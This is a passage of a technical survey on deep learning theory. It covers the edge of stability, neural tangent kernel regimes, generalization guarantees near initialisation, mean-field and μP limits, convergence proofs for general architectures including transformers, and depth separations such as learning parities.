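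In the near-initialisation regime with squared error, the sharpness is roughly the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix and hardly changes, so a step size that is safe at the start remains safe. In ordinary networks, by contrast, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss rose on some steps but fell over longer periods. When they reduced the step size partway through training, the sharpness rose again to the new threshold.

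When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with very small steps to approximate gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the stability threshold throughout would require a step size about 350 times smaller than the largest stable one at the start. For a small fully connected network with cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps with a step size that was always stable and 1,000 with a larger one. Existing convergence proofs do not explain why the larger steps work.

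Cohen and colleagues also found that the sharpness rose less in wider networks, as the infinite-width theory predicts, and less in shallow networks or on easy tasks. With SGD, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises only if it starts below its eventual stable level and the effective step size leaves room for an increase. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold from a relation between consecutive steps of gradient descent.

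*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that large step sizes also break the correspondence between trained networks and kernels, as does weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step. In results collected by Adlam and colleagues, a convolutional network trained with small steps and no weight decay reached 84.4% accuracy, close to its kernel's 84.8%. Large steps and weight decay raised the network's accuracy to 86.7%. Fort and colleagues cite a result that even infinitely wide networks leave the kernel regime, and outperform the NTK, if the step size exceeds a limit set by the initial sharpness.

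### Where the regime is a fair model

The approximation is best for wide networks trained with small steps and no weight decay. Using it also seems to reduce performance only slightly when the architecture has few useful features to learn. Lee found that kernels outperformed fully connected networks, though not convolutional ones. That advantage may depend on the training data. In Adlam and colleagues' comparison with augmented images, the kernel reached 64.1% accuracy, while fully connected networks reached 65.3% with small steps and 69.4% with large ones.

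Kernels can also be good predictors on scientific data. Adlam and colleagues predicted the effects of mutations in a viral protein used in gene therapy, and their kernels beat the best reported method on three of six data splits. In predicting the biological activity of molecules, their kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two trained networks of a similar kind, although the best specialised method reached 0.301. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the kernel's accuracy of 44.7% fell between those of two modern networks trained without data augmentation. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Calculating such a kernel for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours, and the computation per pair of images grows with the square of the number of pixels.

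The NTK can be useful even for networks outside the near-initialisation regime. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) uses the kernel to look for features that networks have learned, and stresses that these networks are outside that regime.

The assumption that weights stay close to their initial values may suit fine-tuning better than training from scratch. A pretrained model already has useful features, and if its predictions on the new task are nearly right, its weights may not need to move far. Experiments by Fort and colleagues also suggest this, since a linear approximation worked well once the network had trained for a while. Chizat and colleagues' bound for squared error applies to any starting weights, including pretrained ones. It is tighter when the initial error is smaller and gets looser as training goes on, so it is more useful for short fine-tuning runs on tasks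 close to the original one.

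## Accurate networks near the random starting point

A companion family of theorems concerns accuracy on new data. These theorems compare the trained network with some unknown, simpler function that may predict the labels well. Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) proved in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers* that a wide network trained by SGD does nearly as well on new data as the best such function. With high probability, a network that imitates the function lies very close to the random starting weights, and SGD quickly reaches one that is about as good. In this section, "Allen-Zhu and colleagues" means these three, not Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, who proved the convergence theorem for deep networks.

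### The target and its loss

Allen-Zhu and colleagues call the simpler function a target network. With one output, it has the form

F*(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · φᵢ(uᵢ·x) · (vᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to p.

The vectors uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1, each aᵢ is between −1 and 1, and each φᵢ is a smooth activation function. Inputs have length 1 and a last coordinate of ½. If every vᵢ is the unit vector along that last coordinate, the final factor is constant and F* is an ordinary network with one hidden layer of p neurons.

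OPT is the population loss of the best target with at most p neurons and limited complexity (defined below). The theorem guarantees that SGD's population loss, averaged over its steps, is at most OPT + ε. It covers cross-entropy, squared error with bounded labels, and other convex losses that don't change too fast. OPT can be above zero, so if noisy labels give even the best target a loss of 0.2, the guaranteed bound is 0.2 + ε.

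To measure complexity, Allen-Zhu and colleagues write each activation function as a power series, φ(z) = Σᵢ cᵢzⁱ, and define

C_s(φ) = C · Σᵢ (i + 1)^1.75 · |cᵢ| and C_ε(φ) = Σᵢ (Cⁱ + (C · √(log(1/ε)/i))ⁱ) · |cᵢ|.

C_s controls how many samples SGD needs, and C_ε controls how wide the network must be. The suggested value of the large constant C is 10,000. At this value, the sine function has a C_s of about 54,000, but its C_ε exceeds 10⁴³⁴² because the terms Cⁱ/i! add up to about half of e^10,000. The required width is polynomial in C_ε, so for a sine target the theorem shows how the requirements scale but does not give a realistic width.

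The power series of tanh and the sigmoid (another S-shaped function) converge only for small z. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cut each series off after about log(1/ε) terms, which keeps C_s bounded and makes C_ε polynomial in 1/ε.

### What a random hidden layer already contains

SGD trains a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons. The hidden weights and biases start as Gaussian random values with variance 1/m. The output weights are typically about ε in size, which keeps the initial output close to zero. SGD changes only the hidden weights.

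Whether a single neuron is active on an input carries little information, but a weighted average of these on/off signals over many random neurons can reproduce any smooth function. The indicator-to-function lemma makes this precise. For every smooth φ and every vector u of length 1, there is a weighting function h such that, for every input x,

the average of h(w·u, b) · 1[w·x + b ≥ 0] is within ε of φ(u·x).

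The average is over standard Gaussian weights w and biases b. The weighting h depends on the neuron's own random numbers and on u, but not on the input.

For φ(z) = z, h = 2√π · (w·u) works exactly. The neurons active on x tend to have weight vectors that point towards x, so their average w·u is larger when x is closer to u. For φ(z) = z², h can be 2π · ((w·u)² − 1) for neurons with negative biases, and minus that for the rest. Allen-Zhu and colleagues obtain the other powers from Hermite polynomials, which are suited to Gaussian averages, and combine them using the power series. They also cap h so that its largest value is at most C_ε(φ) and its root-mean-square size is at most C_s(φ).

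The lemma translates directly into a change of weights. To imitate one term φ(u·x) · (v·x) of the target, change the weight vector of neuron j by

Δwⱼ = (aⱼ/(s²m)) · h(√m · wⱼ·u, √m · bⱼ) · v,

where aⱼ is now the neuron's output weight and s is the typical size of the output weights. If the neuron is active, this changes the output by aⱼ · (Δwⱼ·x). That product contains aⱼ²/s², which averages 1, so the random signs drop out and the m small contributions add up to the desired term. For a target with p neurons, the changes for all p terms are simply added together.

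A sum of m random contributions differs from its average by about C_ε(φ)/√m, which is one reason the width must be polynomial in C_ε(φ) and 1/ε. Each neuron's weights start at order 1/√m and change by order 1/m, so making the network a hundred times wider makes the relative change ten times smaller.

The random starting point lies near an accurate network for every smooth target function, even though it contains no information about the target. This is because its neurons are so varied that some weighted combination of them approximates any given smooth function.

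### Freezing the activation pattern

This construction assumes that every neuron stays active or inactive on the same inputs as at the start. Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore define a second network, G, whose activation pattern never changes and whose output is linear in the trained weights. They then show that the real network stays close to G, a step they call coupling.

With one output and a step size η of about 1/(εm), no neuron moves further than about t/m in t steps. As in the two-layer convergence proof, only neurons whose input starts near zero can switch. Starting inputs have a typical size of 1/√m, so this is a share of about t/√m, or t√m neurons. Each of them changes the output by at most its output weight times the distance moved, or ε · t/m. The two networks therefore differ by at most about

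t√m · εt/m = εt²/√m.

The number of steps doesn't depend on the width, as shown below, so this difference vanishes as the network gets wider.

The proof also requires the gradients of the two networks to agree, which takes more width. For a fixed target, the powers of ε in that part of the proof imply a width of order 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.1, this is 10 billion neurons, even before multiplying by the other factors.

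### Why the width cancels

Since G is linear in its weights, its loss is convex in them, and the standard analysis of SGD on convex functions applies. Let W* be the nearby weights constructed above, D their distance from the start, and g the largest length of a gradient. One step of SGD changes the squared distance to W* as follows:

‖W(t+1) − W*‖² = ‖W(t) − W*‖² − 2η⟨∇, W(t) − W*⟩ + η²‖∇‖².

By convexity, the inner product is on average at least the excess loss, meaning the loss at W(t) minus the loss at W*. As long as the excess is large, each step brings the weights closer to W*. This can't continue for long, because the squared distance starts at D² and can't fall below zero. Adding up T steps gives what learning theorists call a regret bound:

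average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηg²/2, which equals Dg/√T for the best step size.

With one output, D is of order p · C_s/(s√m) and g is of order s√m, where s is again the typical size of the output weights. Their product is p · C_s. In a wider network W* is closer to the start, but the gradients are longer by the same factor, so the width cancels. Setting p · C_s/√T equal to ε gives

T = p² · C_s²/ε² steps, up to logarithms.

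Halving ε therefore takes four times as many steps, and k outputs take k³ times as many steps as one. The number of steps depends on the width only through logarithms. The theorem also requires ε to be below 1/(pk · C_s). For a target with a single sine neuron, this limit is about 0.00002, and at that limit T is already about 9 × 10¹⁸ steps.

### Fresh samples and a single pass

SGD uses one sample per step, so it uses at most T samples, a number that grows as 1/ε². The proof as written requires a larger training set because it bounds the gap between training loss and population loss simultaneously for all networks in a small ball around the starting point. For a fixed target, this bound is of order 1/(ε√n), where n is the training set size, so keeping the gap to order ε requires n to grow as 1/ε⁴. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention a longer proof that would reduce this to 1/ε², but don't present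 it.

With 1/ε⁴ samples and 1/ε² steps, SGD uses a small share of the training set and rarely sees any sample twice. In practice, developers of image classifiers usually make many passes over the data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues combine their theorem with the convergence theorem to explain the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. In their explanation, SGD memorises random labels but learns when a target fits the labels well. However, the two theorems cover different lengths of training, so together they don't prove that a network is still accurate once it has reached zero training loss. This gap matters most when the labels are noisy, because reaching zero loss then means fitting the noise.

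They also suggest that the theorem explains why wider networks often have lower test error, since a wider network can compete with more complex targets. But this argument only shows that the upper bound on the error falls as the set of targets grows, not that the error itself does.

### Three layers

Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for three-layer networks, which have two hidden layers. It also covers targets that are a smooth function of a weighted sum of other smooth functions, multiplied by another such sum. For example, a three-layer network can learn cos(100 · u·x) · e^(100 · v·x) with a width and number of samples polynomial in 1/ε. Allen-Zhu and colleagues don't know how to do the same with a two-layer network.

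The proof can no longer rely on convexity because, with a frozen activation pattern, the useful part of the output contains the product VW. Here W and V are the changes to the first and second hidden matrices. Both changes start at zero, where the gradient of their product is also zero, as at the saddle point of a linear network with two weights.

A random movement can still lower the loss. Suppose that W moves by √η · ΣW* and V by √η · V*Σ, where V* and W* are nearby weights that imitate the target and Σ multiplies the signal from each first-layer neuron by +1 or −1 at random. Terms that contain Σ once average to zero. In the product Σ appears twice, and applying the same signs twice restores the original, so ηV*W* remains. The loss therefore curves downwards in some direction. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that whenever the loss is well above OPT, either such a movement or a slight shrinking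 of the weights reduces the objective. To turn this into a guarantee, they modify SGD:

| Change to plain SGD | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the weights | smooths ReLU's kinks, so that curvature is well defined |
| Gaussian noise in each step | helps SGD leave saddle points |
| random signs, similar to dropout (which switches off random neurons) | makes the number of samples almost independent of width |
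| weight decay after each round of steps | removes false patterns picked up along the way |
| an explicit penalty on large weights | spreads the learned information over many neurons |

The smoothing is necessary because the second derivative of ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, and ignoring the kinks would give wrong conclusions about curvature. For example, the second derivative of −|z| is also zero everywhere except at its kink, but −|z| is not convex.

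With probability at least 99%, the modified algorithm reaches a population loss of at most (1 + γ) · OPT + ε. Here γ is any chosen constant up to ¼, not a margin. If OPT is 0.2 and γ is ¼, the bound is 0.25 + ε, so the network may remain worse than the target however long it trains. The number of steps is polynomial in the width, whereas for two-layer networks it was almost independent of the width. Without the random signs, the number of samples would grow as m^1.5, still more slowly than the number of weights, which is roughly m².

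Allen-Zhu and colleagues believe that practical training doesn't need the added noise. They also compared their penalty, which acts on the fourth powers of the neurons' weight norms, with ordinary weight decay, and found about the same test error and spread of weights across neurons.

Their main experiment used random inputs with four coordinates and the target

(sin 3x₁ + sin 3x₂ + sin 3x₃ − 2)² · cos 7x₄.

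The experiment compared two-layer and three-layer networks, versions of both with only the output layer trained, and linearised versions, with the step size and weight decay tuned for each. Three-layer networks with trained hidden layers did best. This shows that the extra layer can help, but not how often it does, because the constant 7 was chosen to make the contrast between two and three layers as clear as possible.

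### Which targets the theorems leave out

ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no power series there. Smooth functions that approximate it to within ε have a complexity of 2^(O(1/ε)). With a constant of 1 in the exponent and ε = 0.01, that is about 10³⁰. The theorems show that ReLU networks can learn smooth targets, but their guarantees are therefore not efficient for targets that are themselves ReLU networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite work suggesting that such targets could be hard for SGD.

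Large weights in the target also increase the number of steps. Replacing sin z with sin 10z multiplies C_s by about 140,000 and the number of steps by about 2 × 10¹⁰. Better proofs can't remove this problem entirely, because a sigmoid with very large weights is almost a yes/no threshold, and under a known hardness assumption no polynomial-time algorithm can always do nearly as well as the best threshold.

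Arora and colleagues claim that their theorem on two-layer networks requires less smoothness than Allen-Zhu and colleagues' does. Their example is φ(z) = z · arctan(z/2), for which C_ε is infinite. But its power series converges for all |z| < 2, so the truncation that Allen-Zhu and colleagues use for tanh should work here too, with a larger width. Arora and colleagues' class of targets is also narrower in one respect. Because their network has no biases, the class covers only linear functions and even powers of z, which excludes the sine.

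The theory also covers networks of at most three layers. Microsoft Research acknowledged this limit in its post, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues list deeper networks as an open problem.

### Can anyone check that a good target exists?

Arora and colleagues object that the training data don't show whether a small, accurate target exists, and that this is hard to determine even after the large network is trained. They call the assumption "in some sense unverifiable". They instead propose a bound that depends on the training labels and can be calculated before training.

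Allen-Zhu and colleagues' theorem holds for every source of data. It compares SGD with the best available target, whatever its loss, so it doesn't assume that a good target exists. Such comparisons are standard in learning theory, where results that need no assumptions about the data are often preferred. If every target is poor, the theorem is still true, but its guarantee is weak.

Test data can also show that no target in the class has a low loss. If a network meets the theorem's conditions and still has a population loss of 0.3 after training, then no target in the class can have a loss below 0.3 − ε. A low loss after training does not prove that the class contains a low-loss target, because the large network may have learned a function that no small target can express.

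The objection is stronger when the theorem is used to explain why networks work in practice. Explaining why they classify photographs well would require a reason to think that OPT is small for photographs, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

### Clustered data

Li and Liang had earlier assumed that the data fall into k classes, each made up of ℓ clusters, such as different ways of writing the digit 1. They also assumed that clusters from different classes are at least Δ apart and that no cluster is wider than Δ/(8ℓ). A straight line doesn't have to separate the classes. For example, one class may have clusters around (0, 0) and (2, 2), and the other around (0, 2) and (2, 0).

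They proved that, with high probability, a two-layer ReLU network trained by SGD then misclassifies at most a share ε of new samples. The required width and number of samples are polynomial in k, ℓ, 1/Δ and 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, and don't depend on the input dimension. The proof again compares the real gradient with one calculated from the initial activation pattern. The latter stays large until the classification error is small, and in a wide network few neurons switch on or off before then.

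In their synthetic test, the data were 1,000-dimensional and formed 20 clusters in ten classes. Test accuracy quickly approached 100%. Less than 10% of the activation pattern changed, and the weights moved by less than 10% of their initial norm. The total change in the weights had about 20 large singular values, matching the number of clusters. Results on MNIST were similar but less clear-cut.

It is easier to examine whether data form clusters than whether a target exists, but distances between raw images may not reflect the clusters. Li and Liang acknowledge that real classes may be separated only under some other measure of distance.

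### Deeper networks

In *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, Cao and Gu (2019) extended such guarantees to networks of any fixed depth on two-class problems. They assume that a model built from random features separates the classes by a margin. Reaching a classification error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ samples and a width of about 1/ε¹⁴. For ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 samples and 10¹⁴ neurons per layer, leaving out constants and logarithms.

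A few months later, Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of samples to about 1/ε². Instead of a smooth target, they use the network's own linear approximation at the start, with the change in each weight matrix limited to R/√m. For a width of at least order n⁷, the expected classification error is at most

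4 × (the best such linear model's average loss on the n samples) + O(LR/√n),

plus a small term for the failure probability. A larger R allows better linear models but increases the second term. The bound is informative only if some linear model fits well, since an average loss of 0.25 already makes it 1.

The proof uses each sample exactly once. SGD computes the loss on each sample before training on it, so that loss is an unbiased estimate of the current network's population loss. The average of these losses over the whole pass estimates the population loss, and a regret bound limits that average. The theorem needs fresh samples because, on a second pass, the network would be tested on samples it had already been trained on.

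The most recent version, by Li and colleagues, compares gradient descent with any reference network near the start. The guarantee depends on the reference network's loss and its distance from the initial weights. For two classes with margin γ, they prove that a network with L hidden layers trained on n samples has a population loss of order L⁶/(γ²n). This bound falls as 1/n, whereas earlier bounds for deep ReLU networks fell as 1/√n, so halving the bound takes about twice as many samples instead of four times as many. The bound still grows quickly with depth. With 50,000 samples, a margin of 0.1 and all constants set to 1, it is 0.13 for two hidden layers but 1.5 for three, which is too large to guarantee better performance than guessing.

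### Inaccurate networks are nearby too

These theorems show that an accurate network lies near the start and that SGD finds one about as good. But a nearby network with zero training loss is not necessarily accurate. Li and Liang's theorem implies that SGD can fit even arbitrary labels without going far from the start, if each training sample counts as its own cluster.

For example, suppose that the data source contains a million equally likely inputs, and that the correct label is a linear function of the input whose coefficient vector has length 1. The training set contains 50,000 of these inputs with their correct labels. If we add 1 to the labels of the other 950,000 and run gradient descent on all million samples, then by the convergence theorem a wide enough network reaches zero loss while every neuron stays close to its starting weights. This network fits the 50,000 training samples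 but is off by 1 on the other 95% of inputs.

The bad network differs from an accurate one in its total distance from the start, which is the square root of the sum of the neurons' squared distances. Arora and colleagues bound the gap between population and training loss for all two-layer networks within a total distance B of the start. If the loss is the absolute error, capped at 1, the gap in a wide network trained on n samples is at most about B · √(2/n). The bad network has a gap of 0.95 with n = 50,000, so it must be at least about 150 away from the start. When gradient descent trains on the correctly labelled training set alone, it moves the network a total distance of at most about 3, however many samples there are.

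Cao and Gu's earlier paper contains a bound of this kind for deep networks, which also weakens as the radius grows. Closeness to the starting point therefore guarantees accuracy only within a small enough radius. Both networks in the example count as "near" when measured neuron by neuron, but gradient descent on the training set stops far short of the bad one.

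## Networks that learn new features: what has been proved

In the near-initialisation regime, hidden layers keep the features they start with. Proofs are harder when the features change, because the Gram matrix no longer stays close to a known limit. Researchers have proved several results for this case, but each lacks something that the earlier theorems had, such as a finite width, ordinary gradient descent, mild conditions on the data or a rate of convergence.

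### A task that defeats every kernel method

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, compare networks and kernels on targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + α · G(F(x)).

F is a simple signal, G(F) is a more complicated one built from it, and α is small, so F contributes most of the output. In the test case, each input has d coordinates that are +1 or −1 at random. Only k of them affect the target, and the learner isn't told which. The target has k outputs, each equal to one of the relevant coordinates plus α times the product of all k.

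Their network has two hidden layers and a residual link. Leaving out biases, it computes

u(x) = A · φ(Wx), and then the output u(x) + A · φ(V · u(x)),

where φ is ReLU and A is a fixed random matrix. SGD trains W and V together. In the table, C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k coordinates out of d, which is roughly d^k/k!. The network's figures leave out logarithms and factors that depend only on k.

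| Method | Number of samples | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained by SGD | about d/α⁸ | at most about α⁴ |
| Any kernel method | up to C(d, k)/1000 | above α²/16 for at least 99% of the possible targets |

With k = 10 and α = d^(−0.1), the network needs about d^1.8 samples, while a kernel method needs at least order d^10.

A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n fixed functions, one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights, so all possible predictions lie in a space of at most n dimensions. The products of k coordinates are uncorrelated with one another, so such a space can contain good approximations to only about n of them. Linear regression on any fixed list of features has the same limit.

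The network avoids it by learning in stages. The first hidden layer has the simple task of finding the k relevant coordinates. The residual link passes them on, so the second layer has to learn a function of k numbers instead of d. The first layer learns F only to within an error of order α, because the composite signal interferes. This causes an error of order α² in α · G(F), which is squared to give the α⁴ in the table. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their follow-up work removes this error floor, because training the second layer can also correct the first.

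In this proof, W and V stay so close to their starting values that few neurons switch on or off. But the first block's combined output, u(x), grows from near zero to an approximation of F(x), and the second layer takes u(x) as its input. The second layer therefore uses learned features, which the linear approximation at initialisation excludes. The layers also interact in the earlier three-layer theorem, but Allen-Zhu and Li note that some kernels can learn that theorem's targets about as efficiently.

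The advantage may appear only for very long inputs. The theorem requires α to be exponentially small in k, and the network's sample count grows as 1/α⁸. If we keep the paper's factor of k² and set all other constants to 1, then for k = 6 and α = 1/64 the network's bound falls below the kernels' only when d exceeds about 24,000.

Allen-Zhu and Li also ran a small experiment with 30 input bits, 15 outputs and α = 0.3. A model that learned F perfectly but ignored the composite signal would have an error of 15 × 0.3² = 1.35. With 500 training samples, the three-layer ResNet's error fell below 1.35, while the errors of kernels and ordinary two- and three-layer networks did not. When they made F weaker than the composite signal, learning the composite signal became practically impossible. They do not prove a separation between ordinary fully connected networks and kernels.

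### The mean-field limit

Dividing a two-layer network's output by m instead of √m, as described earlier, lets its features keep moving at any width:

f(x) = (1/m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · φ(wᵣ·x).

This output depends only on the distribution of the neurons' weights, meaning the share of neurons that has each set of weights. In the mean-field limit, where m goes to infinity, training changes this distribution. Mixing two distributions averages their outputs, and squared error is convex in the output, so the loss is convex in the distribution, though not in the weights.

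In the earlier example with label 2 at x = 1 and label 1 at x = −1, a single neuron can get stuck at w = −1. If half the neurons have w = 4 and half have w = −2, the average output of all the neurons is 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1, so the loss is zero.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent has to move each neuron gradually, and a neuron may stop on the way. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, start with neurons in every direction. They prove that, under some further conditions, training ends at a global minimum if it converges.

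Mean-field theory allows features to move during training, but it generally gives no polynomial bound on the width and no rate of convergence. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*, list both as the main limitations of mean-field results. A finite network follows the mean-field limit closely at first, but the usual bounds on the gap can grow exponentially with training time. Some papers do prove convergence rates for two-layer networks, for example by adding noise to training.

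### Deep networks under μP

The mean-field scaling causes another problem in deep networks. If a hidden layer's weights start at random with size 1/m, a sum of m of them has a typical size of only 1/√m. At a width of 10,000, each such layer makes the signal 100 times smaller. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that with more than four layers, features and gradients vanish in the infinite-width limit. They instead study the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which sets each layer's initial weight size and step size according to the width.

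| Scaling | Hidden weights at the start | Output weights at the start | Hidden features in very wide networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/√m | 1/√m | stay almost fixed |
| Mean-field | 1/m | 1/m | change, but collapse in deep networks |
| μP | 1/√m | 1/m | change and stay diverse |

Under μP, one gradient step changes each entry of a hidden matrix by about 1/m. A neuron's input combines m of these changes, which mostly reinforce each other, so it changes by about 1. With standard scaling, the step size has to shrink as 1/m to keep training stable, so each entry changes by about m^(−3/2) and the neuron's input by only about 1/√m.

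Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, in an infinitely wide network with L hidden layers, the features of the training samples stay linearly independent in every layer throughout training. The proof covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, but not ReLU. It also requires that no two training inputs are perpendicular and that no input has dot products of equal size with two others. Random inputs from a continuous distribution almost always meet these conditions.

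It follows that if the weights stop changing, the network is at a global minimum. Each step changes the output weights by a sum of the samples' last-layer features, each multiplied by that sample's error. When the features are linearly independent, this sum is zero only if every error is zero.

The result doesn't show that training converges, and it gives no rate. It also counts training as converged only if the weights stop changing entirely after some finite step. Training usually approaches a limit without reaching it, and features that are independent at every step could still become dependent in the limit.

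The experiments used only ten CIFAR-10 images from two classes and networks with three hidden layers of 8 to 4,096 neurons. Among the scalings tested, only μP produced both large changes and high diversity in the features as the width grew.

### Changing the algorithm

Another way to get a guarantee is to update one layer at a time instead of running gradient descent on the whole network. Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, gives each hidden layer a target output for each sample and treats these targets as extra variables. The objective is the prediction error at the last layer plus the mismatch between each hidden layer's output and its target. The algorithm works backwards from the output, using gradient steps to adjust one layer's weights, then the targets for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer.

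This method reaches any loss ε > 0 at any depth, and the number of gradient computations grows only as nL · log²(1/ε), ignoring other logarithmic factors. The width can be modest. In one experiment, the training loss fell steadily in a network with four hidden layers of 30 neurons trained on 500 samples.

The proof assumes that the activation function's slope never falls below some positive constant, as in leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. Such a function is invertible, so the algorithm can work out what a layer should have received to produce its target. At the first layer, the algorithm must match targets using the real inputs. Akiyama ensures that it can by assuming the inputs are linearly independent, which means there can be no more samples than input coordinates.

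This assumption makes the problem much easier, because ordinary linear regression already fits any labels exactly when the inputs are linearly independent. CIFAR-10 doesn't satisfy the assumption, since it has far more images than pixel values per image. Akiyama argues that with more samples the algorithm still behaves well, but some error remains at the first layer. For ordinary ReLU, the proof also needs skip connections, fixed output weights and a step that removes negative targets.

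Zheng and colleagues prove exponential convergence for networks of fixed width, again with a modified algorithm. Their Gauss–Newton-type method chooses weight changes that move the network's function, rather than its weights, in the direction of steepest descent. It solves a sequence of small problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the current function. The theorem requires every direction in weight space to have a distinct effect on the function near the current weights, and the best solution to each small problem to lie nearby. The network then ends up close to the minimum, at a distance that depends partly on how well it can approximate each step.

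### A theorem that covers transformers

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) keeps ordinary gradient descent and covers many more architectures. Its theorem applies to networks built from fully connected, convolutional, attention and normalisation blocks with smooth activation functions, including multi-layer transformers that normalise the input to each block. It assumes squared-error loss and gradient steps computed on the whole training set.

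For almost every starting point and almost every set of inputs from a continuous distribution, gradient descent brings the gradient's norm below a chosen threshold. The step size must be below a limit that depends on how quickly the gradient changes near the training path, and must avoid finitely many exceptional values. The proof may also require a tiny rescaling of the blocks before training. Wang estimates that, under further assumptions about initialisation and architecture, the permitted step size depends on depth and on the smaller dimension of each weight matrix, but not on the largest width.

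As in the two-layer proof, the argument uses μ, the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of gradients at the current step. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − c · ημ/n, where η is the step size and c is a positive constant. In the near-initialisation regime, μ stays above a fixed positive number, so the loss shrinks to zero at a linear rate. Wang proves only that μ is positive at every step, so it may shrink during training. If the factors were 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the bound would fall at every step but never below half the initial loss.

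A separate theorem shows that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum. A set of measure zero has no volume, so a random point almost never lands in it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds a global minimum, because a bad local minimum can be a single point, which has measure zero, and still attract gradient descent from a region around it. Wang acknowledges that training may approach points in the excluded set.

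Only one block has to be wide, but the width Wang gives as sufficient is more than nd neurons, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of outputs. Inputs and outputs have the same dimension in Wang's setup, so this comes to about 154 million neurons for CIFAR-10. The underlying condition requires that block to have more weights than there are output values to fit, so a language model trained on more tokens than it has weights can't satisfy it. The theorem doesn't cover SGD, Adam or changing step sizes.

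### Where depth helps

Hierarchical targets offer a clearer reason to use many layers. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies data generated by a tree of rules. A label expands into s symbols, each of these expands into s more, and so on for L levels. Each expansion uses one of r equally likely rules. The learner receives only the label and the symbols at the bottom level.

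When a tree of hidden symbols generates the data, a convolutional network with L layers can provably learn the label from roughly r^L samples if gradient descent trains one layer at a time. Different groups of symbols that come from the same hidden symbol carry the same information about the label, so a layer trained to predict the label gives them nearly the same output. The next layer then has one less level of the tree to learn. The proof assumes that each group of symbols can come from only one hidden symbol, and that the network's connections match the tree.

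The paper that introduced these models conjectured that a shallow network would need about r^(s^L) samples. With four rules, two symbols per expansion and four levels, that is 4.3 billion, compared with 256 for the deep network. Nobody has proved this half of the conjecture.

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both halves for a different target. The inputs are d random signs, where d is a power of two. The target is a weighted sum of products of neighbouring coordinates: the pairs x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and so on, then groups of four, then groups of eight, up to the product of all d. A network with about log₂ d layers first finds the pairs, then combines them into products of four, and so on. For d = 1,024, there are about 524,000 possible pairs at the first level, compared with about 10³⁰⁸ possible products in total.

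The training method is again a special one that adjusts one weight at a time and one layer at a time. The lower bound applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth activation functions and weight matrices of limited norm. Such networks behave like polynomials of degree below √d when d is large enough, but much of the target consists of products of at least √d coordinates. With two hidden layers and all constants set to 1, d must exceed about 10³⁵⁰ before the stated bound on the degree falls below √d.

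*The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses target functions with Gaussian inputs, where each learned layer reduces the number of directions that matter to the next. It reports that deep networks need far fewer samples than shallow ones, though Ren, Dandi and colleagues describe its guarantee for general depth as partial and conditional. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) studies related targets but uses spectral estimates, one layer at a time, instead of gradient descent.

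With all these targets, the early layers can learn something before the later layers have learned anything. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) turns this into a criterion, under which depth helps when each layer exposes a simple, statistically detectable signal for the next, but not for arbitrary compositions of functions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which the network failed once F became too weak, is consistent with this.

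### What gradient descent cannot learn

The product of all d coordinates is an example of a parity, which is the product of some subset of the input signs. Gradient descent can learn it as part of the hierarchical target because it can learn the shorter products first and build on them. When the target is a single unknown parity, the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is involved.

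With squared error, the labels y affect the gradient for a weight w only through the average of y · ∂f/∂w. There are 2^d parities of d random signs, all uncorrelated with one another. The squared correlations of any fixed function with all of them add up to 1, so the typical correlation is about 2^(−d/2). For d = 100 this is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, far below the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. Gradient descent with any realistic amount of noise would take almost the same path whichever parity produced the labels.

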